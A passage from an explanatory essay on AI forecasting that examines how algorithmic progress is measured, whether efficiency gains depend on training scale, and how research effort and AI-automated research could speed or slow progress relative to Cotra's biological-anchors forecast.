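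Whether Millidge is right depends partly on the measure of capability. FineWeb-Edu may suit HellaSwag unusually well. Gundlach finds Millidge's argument more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Training on a large collection of worked solutions can greatly raise a model's mathematics score while barely improving how well it predicts Wikipedia text. This may be one reason the benchmark studies find faster progress than the text-prediction study.

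Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning to benchmarks by estimating models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With their average k, this difference equals about a twofold saving in compute, which is small compared with several years of progress. However, the test covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards.

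For Cotra's forecast, savings from data count as much as savings from algorithms, since both reduce the FLOP required. But savings from data are less safe to extrapolate to a transformative model. Developers can use a better training method on almost any task, while a collection of mathematics solutions helps mainly with mathematics. Somebody would have to produce equally good examples of whatever a transformative model needs to learn.

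### Distillation and post-training

Distillation makes it harder to measure how far compute requirements have fallen, because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used for the larger model it learned from. The same problem arises when a large model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one.

Ho and colleagues therefore left out models they believed were distilled. Including them lowered the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year, which suggests that distillation is not the main reason the estimate is so high. But developers rarely disclose which models they have distilled, so some distilled models almost certainly remained in the sample. Scher deliberately included distilled models, which suits a measure of catch-up progress but not Cotra's forecast.

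Post-training can distort the estimates in both directions. Most of the compute figures cover only pre-training. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% for the great majority of the models in the data, but some recent ones, including Grok 4, used far more. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, leaving it out makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before answering. Scher used their scores at the highest effort setting, so part of what looks like more efficient training is extra computation when the model runs.

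Studies that cover only pre-training miss improvements made afterward. Epoch AI's overview cites estimates that individual post-training techniques typically improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the first reasoning models made a gain equivalent to about 10 times more on some science and mathematics tests. There is too little public data to turn such gains into a yearly trend. Anthropic has published an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training, without explaining it. Multiplying this by the threefold yearly fall in pre-training compute would give ninefold, close to Ho's best guess, but Ho doubts that Anthropic meant the figure to be relied on heavily.

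People inside the companies know more about their own training runs, but they may not be measuring the same thing either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this involves some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60% through better engineering. It may record the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outside observer would see more compute and the same efficiency as before, so a forecast that multiplied the company's growth in compute by its reported algorithmic gains would count the improvement twice.

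### The price of running a model

Reports that AI is getting cheaper usually refer to the price of using a trained model, not the compute needed to train it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks at prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effects of competition, they looked at *open-weight* models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year.

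Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate depended heavily on how well a model performed. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell about 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The threefold figure for running costs matches the best-known figure for training compute, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, as each new generation of large models produces better small ones. Training and running costs can also move in opposite directions, because a developer can train a small model on far more text than would be economical for training alone, using extra compute once to make every later answer cheaper. Cotra forecasts when somebody could afford the training run, so a falling price per answer does not by itself bring her date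 closer.

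## Do better algorithms save the same share of compute at every scale?

Nearly all of these estimates, like Cotra's halving times, are based on the assumption that better algorithms divide the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. Under this assumption, an innovation that halves the compute needed to match a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP also halves the compute needed to match a run of 10³⁴ FLOP. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the whole curve shifts left without changing shape.

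An innovation could also make the curve steeper by saving a larger share of compute in larger training runs, which is called a *scale-dependent improvement*. Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors allows for this, because the number of training samples a model needs grows as P^α, where P is the number of parameters. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut training compute about 8-fold for a model with a billion parameters and 25-fold for one with a hundred trillion.

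The measurements come from training runs that used less than about 10²⁷ FLOP, often far less, while the medians of Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If savings depend on scale, the measured rates could be badly wrong for runs that large.

### Methods from 2006 with fifty times the compute

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that the assumption has absurd implications when applied to the past. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006, when deep learning was just getting started, and 2021. Methods from before deep learning should then reproduce any 2021 result, given 50 times the compute. By the same arithmetic, a language model built without the Transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's compute, and the techniques of 2006 should play professional-level Go with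 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

His reason is that the older methods could not use so much compute. In 2006, neural networks with many layers failed to train, and making networks wider helped little. The winning 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better answers by putting the same effort into one larger model.

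Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reprints several replies. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, took the objection further by asking whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute makes it better, and that returns diminish steeply above it. A new method may be only modestly more efficient inside the old method's range, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving above that range.

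In Paul Christiano's chess example, software from about twenty years after the 1995 computer championship could have won it with roughly 50 times less compute than the winner used. But there is hardly an answer to how much compute the 1995 program would need to play as well as the later one, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". The measured gain depends on the level of play, just as it depends on whether a benchmark target is easy or hard.

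Cotra's assumption can still be right if the multiplier only has to hold near the current method and the current scale. Her forecast starts from the methods of 2020, so it doesn't imply that anybody could have scaled up the methods of 2006. I think this is a fair reply about methods but a weaker one about scale, because the medium-horizon requirement is more than eleven orders of magnitude above the AlphaStar run, far from the current scale. Researchers can test whether the multiplier holds for small changes to one method, and whether it holds when the method itself changes.

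### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* inferred from its fitted equation. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

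| Component | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original scheme | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function, instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
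| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05x |

Even these modest savings do not multiply. When the team reverted four components together to make a "retro" Transformer, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, compared with the 3.55-fold loss expected from the separate results. (Individual training runs, rather than curves fitted to many runs, give 2.7-fold.) They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

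The experiments account for less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Innovations that the team could not test add less than another factor of ten, based on estimates from other papers. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The team then compared whole architectures at a range of sizes. Before 2017, the standard language model was the *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer processes all the pieces together. The team trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to about 29 million on the same web text, and recorded the lowest loss each reached with a given amount of compute.

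An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and a later revision raises them to 7.9 and 29. In both versions, the Transformer's advantage roughly quadruples when training compute increases thirtyfold.

The curves for the modern and retro Transformers were almost parallel, as were those for AdamW and plain gradient descent. A constant multiplier is therefore a decent approximation for refinements within one architecture over the range tested, but it fails for the change of architecture.

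Yudkowsky was therefore right about his GPT-2 example. According to the revised curves, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, two years before GPT-2, whereas his reading of Cotra's model implied a factor of two. His explanation fits less well. The LSTM kept improving in these experiments, but more slowly than the Transformer, so matching a Transformer would take far more compute but would not be impossible.

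### Why a steeper curve makes the gain grow

Each architecture's results lie close to a *power law*, a curve on which every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. No model can predict text perfectly, so the law applies to the loss above an unavoidable minimum, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.9. If C is training compute, their fitted curves are

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

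Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

Suppose that an LSTM trained with C reaches some loss, and that a Transformer reaches it with C/g, so that g is the gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × (C/g)^(−0.093),

and solving for g gives

g = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28.

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so the gain almost doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

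| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 26x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 90x |
| 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 650x |

The last two rows are extrapolations. For the retro Transformer, whose exponent is 0.089, the gain under the same formula grows by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

### From small experiments to the frontier

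The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended spending most of it on a larger model. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly.

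Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change rather than testing it by experiment. They assumed DeepMind's formula for loss is correct and worked out how much compute a developer following Kaplan's recipe would waste. The waste is small near 10²⁰ FLOP and grows to around tenfold at the largest scales in use today.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all the gains to the size of the largest training runs in each year. Their 2025 preprint puts the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and so does the abstract of the version they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The later revision reduces it to 3,360-fold, which is the better figure to use. That total is the product of 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two changes depend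 on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude.

The revised total works out to a gain of about 2.1-fold per year from 2012 to 2023, or a halving time of a little over 11 months. This total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data and smaller innovations might explain the gap.

Progress was slower at a fixed small scale than at the frontier. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the preprint's figures for 2017 to 2025. Measured at the growing scale of the largest training runs, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, so the compute required halved about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold, a halving about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues put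 the gains at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

The total is much less certain than the small-scale results. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that reaching 10²³ means "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In the revision, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

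An LSTM curve fitted below 10¹⁸ FLOP could mislead at larger scales, as Kaplan's recipe did. That recipe came from fitting curves to models that were too small, among other errors, and it wasted a lot of compute only when developers followed it at larger scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, many researchers thought plain gradient descent was inherently bad at training Transformers until others found settings that nearly closed its performance gap.

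The team ran no experiments on training data. They rely on another study, in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the researchers behind it claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. The team also left out post-training.

Older observational evidence points the other way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted versions of its equation in which the exponents changed over time. The estimated changes were close to zero, and a version in which progress came only through the exponents predicted about as badly as one with no progress. This is evidence against the curve steepening steadily. It is weaker evidence against a single jump in 2017, because a small yearly change would describe a jump poorly and the data include no LSTMs trained at the scale of recent Transformers. The study estimated a compute saving of about 60-fold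 from the move to Transformers, which is the saving the curves above give for an LSTM trained with roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Benchmark data cannot yet show whether better algorithms save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues considered whether progress had changed the slope k in their equation instead of the level b, but they had too few leading models at very different scales to tell. Their rough estimates of how much capability rose each year at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with no clear pattern across compute levels from 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

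### Innovations that gain or lose with scale

*Mixture of experts*, a design that splits a network into parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text, may be a third scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant gain of at most twofold. Forethought cites two later studies, one with a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

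In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classified innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale, then tested them on a small model. The scale-dependent innovations had no benefit or made the model slightly worse, while the others improved it. All the scale-dependent innovations changed the *attention* mechanism, which a Transformer uses to relate each piece of text to the others. A researcher who could run only small experiments would have had good reason to discard them.

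Some gains shrink with scale instead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Much of the previously reported advantage over AdamW disappeared once every optimiser was properly tuned. The best alternatives still gave modest speedups on small models, but the speedup fell to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. The gains from filtering training data may also shrink. Forethought describes a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

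The two largest known algorithmic gains save a larger share of compute at larger scales, but this is not a general rule. A forecaster who applies a small-scale speedup to an anchor could therefore overestimate or underestimate the savings.

### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes nothing else. The developer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the efficiency gain stays at twofold every year, so the rate of progress is zero.

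*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point with a simpler case. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A study of the whole period would report a tenfold improvement after 2018, or about 1.4-fold a year, even if nobody had invented anything since.

The choice of older algorithm affects the comparison, even within one family. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a modernised LSTM and found that it reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. The other experiments compared today's Transformer with the LSTM of the mid-2010s, so the large gap they found is little evidence of how good recurrent networks could have become if researchers had worked on them as much.

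The right baseline for Cotra's forecast is the methods of 2020, because her compute requirements are for that year. Developers were already using Transformers by then, so her starting point includes their 352-fold gain over LSTMs. A halving time that counts this gain will overstate future progress.

The main gains left from Gundlach and colleagues' list are Chinchilla and mixture of experts. Together they reduce compute about 7-fold by 2023, or nearly twofold a year, whereas Cotra's two-year halving time gives 2.8-fold over the same three years. But Chinchilla may not lower her requirements. Training data grow only as P^0.37 under Kaplan's recipe, while lessons in her report's worked example grow as P^0.8, which is already much closer to Chinchilla's equal growth of data and parameters. Without Chinchilla, the remaining gain is twofold over the three years, which is slower than she assumed.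 If the higher estimates for mixture of experts are right, the gain is again faster than she assumed. None of these figures includes better data or post-training, which may account for much of the progress since 2020.

### Scale dependence in the forecast

A transformative model is a fixed target. If a scale-dependent improvement would cut the compute needed to train it a hundredfold, the requirement falls by that full amount when somebody finds the improvement, and building larger computers afterwards does not lower it further. But in studies that follow the largest models over time, the measured gain from such an improvement keeps rising for years after its discovery because the models keep growing.

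The part of measured progress that comes from growing compute would slow if compute grew more slowly. Suppose, in line with the LSTM results, that the efficiency gain from a better algorithm doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models, measured efficiency rises about 1.5-fold a year without any new ideas. Under Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices, affordable compute grows only about 1.9-fold a year after 2025. Measured efficiency would then rise 1.2-fold a year from the same effect, and less once spending reaches its ceiling.

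Slower compute growth could also delay new discoveries. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in larger experiments, where even a clumsy implementation will beat the old method by a wide margin. The same idea might look worthless at small scale, as the attention changes did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

In its February 2026 overview, Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

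For the anchors, scale dependence could also make future gains much larger than those measured today. For example, a hypothetical innovation might halve the compute needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with the reduction factor again doubling for every tenfold increase in scale.

| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | Saving from this one innovation | Cotra's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 8x | 100x |
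| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 64x | 100x |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 360x | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 700x | 1,000x |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 8,000x | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 66,000x | 100,000x |

The figures are close to Cotra's caps only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen, but in both columns the largest requirements fall the most. Scale-dependent improvements would produce this pattern for a different reason than Cotra's.

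In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress shifts each anchor's distribution without changing its width. An innovation like the one in the table would also narrow the distribution, because it would cut the highest, most pessimistic compute requirements by the largest share. A range of three orders of magnitude would shrink to about 2.1.

No experiment comes close to testing this. The gap between 10¹⁸ FLOP and the medium-horizon anchor is more than sixteen orders of magnitude, over three times as large as the extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic. An improvement that behaved like the optimisers would stop saving compute long before that scale. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could justify expecting either slower or faster progress, since the innovations available at 10³² FLOP may have little in common with those found so far.

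## Should algorithmic progress be a fixed trend or depend on research effort?

In Cotra's model, the compute requirement halves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much research AI companies do. Economists usually treat technology as something people produce using time, equipment and earlier ideas. On that view, better algorithms come from researchers, experiments and, increasingly, AI systems. The two approaches make the same predictions while research grows steadily, but their predictions can be very different when that growth speeds up or slows down.

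### Algorithms as a product of research

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^a × A^(1−b).

- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute requirement. When the requirement halves, A doubles.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
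- L is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers.
- a is how strongly progress responds to effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- b is how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If b is zero, the next doubling takes as much effort as the last one. If b is negative, it takes less.

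(A constant that only sets the units is missing from this version.)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, L^a / A^b. More effort raises it, and past success lowers it. The growth rate stays steady only if L^a and A^b grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of L.

The ratio a/b is the return to research. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

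Suppose that efficiency grows 3x a year while research effort grows 2.5x. The return to research effort is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If effort then grows only 1.3x a year, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency eventually falls to 1.2 × ln 1.3 = 0.31, which is about 1.37x a year. The time it takes compute requirements to halve lengthens from 7.6 months to about 2.2 years, even though research effort is still growing.

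Efficiency growth slows gradually. If a is 1, efficiency is still growing about 2.0x a year one year after hiring slows, and 1.5x a year after five years. If effort stops growing, efficiency keeps rising but more and more slowly, improving about 16-fold over the next decade, compared with 59,000-fold if it had kept tripling every year.

Cotra's halving times seem less strange if algorithmic progress depends on research effort. With a return of 1.2, research effort must grow by about a third each year to produce a two-year halving time, and by 18% to produce a 3.5-year one. These are plausible rates for a mature industry, so her numbers resemble a forecast in which AI research grows more slowly than it has recently.

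### How large is the return?

Estimating the return to research effort requires data on both efficiency and effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods and applies them to software, among other fields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) lists the central estimates from this line of work.

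| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

The vision estimate, which is the most relevant to modern AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Returns to research effort can be high even when progress is slow. Satisfiability solvers have the highest estimated return, although they improved by only 5–15% a year in the competitions Grace studied. This is possible if research effort on them grew even more slowly.

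Forethought argues that these figures leave out improvements made after training and entirely new capabilities, each of which might double the return, so its best guess is 1 to 4. But all the estimates come from periods when computers were also getting faster. If part of the progress came from bigger experiments, researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would achieve less, and Forethought lowers its guess for that case to 0.5 to 2.

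The return also depends on what counts as effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess engines, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes the return look smaller. Cunningham and colleagues use a broader measure. They average the growth of researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They round effort growth to threefold a year, which equals their figure for algorithmic progress and so gives a return of 1.

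An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress directly changes the estimated return to research effort. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same growth in effort implies a return of 2.1. Epoch AI concludes that published estimates of the return "straddle 1" and that some are based on too low a rate of software progress.

### Davidson's model, in which AI joins the research

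In a compute-centric model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson rebuilt Cotra's forecast around research inputs. He kept her distribution for the 2020 compute requirement and her assumption that better software lowers that requirement. But he replaced her fixed halving time with the assumption that software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times each time cumulative spending on software research doubles.

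Davidson expected this spending to grow about 25% a year once investors "wake up" to the value of advanced AI. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.25 gives efficiency growth of 31% a year, which halves compute requirements every 2.2 years. He intended this to be close to Cotra's figure. He knew that most measurements showed efficiency doubling every one or two years, but followed her in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that matter here.

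The models diverge when AI starts to do research. In each time step, Davidson's simulation does the following:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of them at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP, in 2020 terms.
3. It adds the AI systems' work to that of human researchers.
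4. It uses the total to update software and hardware, updates spending, and starts again.

If AI can do half of the tasks in software research, the human researchers can all move to the other half, so every task gets twice as much labour and output at least doubles. Companies can also run far more AI workers than they had people, which raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise output eightfold at most. At 75% of tasks, the gain is between fourfold and about sixtyfold. Experiments add another limit, because they need computing power, which neither people nor AI systems can replace.

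As a result, the halving time shortens as AI improves. These are medians from Davidson's simulations.

| Years before AI can readily do all cognitive tasks | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years |

A constant halving time of two to three years would fit most of this period well but would greatly underestimate progress at the end, when it accelerates. Largely because of this acceleration, the model reaches its milestones earlier than Cotra's does.

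Someone still has to forecast the model's inputs. Davidson assumes that investors notice AI's economic potential when it can do 6% of tasks, and he guesses how fast spending grows afterwards. He calls these assumptions "hacky". The model also leaves out data, which may account for much of the recent progress. The model explains why the halving time should change, but its numbers are not much better grounded than a halving time chosen directly.

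### Can more researchers make up for scarce experiments?

Suppose an AI company gained a million AI researchers overnight but no new chips. Whether its algorithms would improve much faster depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect that more research effort can speed up algorithmic progress even without more chips. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And with abundant labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs beforehand, choose the most informative ones and stop each as soon as the answer was clear. But many promising ideas fail when tested, and companies may only have found their best algorithms because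 they kept building larger computers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output however many researchers there are.

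Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.6, which suggests that researchers and compute are good substitutes. But research on larger models may require larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of FLOP. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to them. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which taken literally would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

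The disagreement depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, each gain in efficiency lets them run more. If they need experiments close to the size of the leading model, efficiency gains don't let them run more, because the same gains increase the effective size of that model. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right.

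Their data could not settle the question. They have 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Their only source for research compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate could be badly distorted if the true ratio changed over time. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the first estimate from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the threshold of 1.

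### What if compute growth slows?

In their study of compute slowdowns, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the case where experiments are the only input that matters. They replace L in the Jones equation with experiment compute, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experiment compute. If companies' compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so does algorithmic efficiency. For example, a threefold yearly gain becomes 1.7-fold.

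They apply this to METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, so slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth both by making training runs smaller and by slowing algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute in the model halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

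OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The conclusion barely changes when Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation. Using a rough estimate that labour accounts for two-thirds of research input, they find that halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also check their model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where time horizon rises with training compute roughly as the model requires. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic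 progress. The model also assumes that AI researchers could not speed up progress on fixed hardware.

Making algorithmic progress depend on research effort matters for a forecast like Cotra's because affordable compute and the compute requirement no longer move independently. In the earlier illustration with a gap of seven orders of magnitude in 2025, the lines cross after about 17 years. If affordable compute grows half as fast and algorithms keep to a fixed schedule, they cross after about 25 years. If algorithmic progress also halves, they cross after 33 years.

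### When would progress sustain its own acceleration?

AI systems that do research could push the other way. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double algorithmic efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would in theory become infinite within eight months, though physical limits would intervene long before that.

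The dividing line between accelerating progress and a fizzle is a return to research of 1, where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Even in a fizzle, efficiency could rise dramatically. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, it still rises about thirtyfold in under a year.

That example assumes AI does all the research and that hardware never limits it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human researchers or compute. It occurs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

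return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' single capability number. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.7), so one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They set the return to research at 1, which means 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise in the score makes research at least 15% more productive.

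Cunningham and colleagues put the actual effect at about 9% per point, but this is a rough calculation, not a measurement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to report a gain of more than ninefold.

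The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gains, and a faster engineer does not make the experiments run faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. With a return of 0.8, the estimate for chess, the threshold rises to 19%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so only the 9% figure would exceed it, not the 4%. The calculation makes it unlikely that AI research was already self-reinforcing across this whole period, but it gives little basis for confidence about the next few years. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues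 think the effect of each point has been growing.

Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration may not last. AI might speed up only some kinds of algorithmic work. The parts of training it did not improve would then use most of the compute, as motor control did in the earlier example. Tadepalli models a similar limit, in which research tasks complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress until AI learns to do them.

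### How much AI research does AI do?

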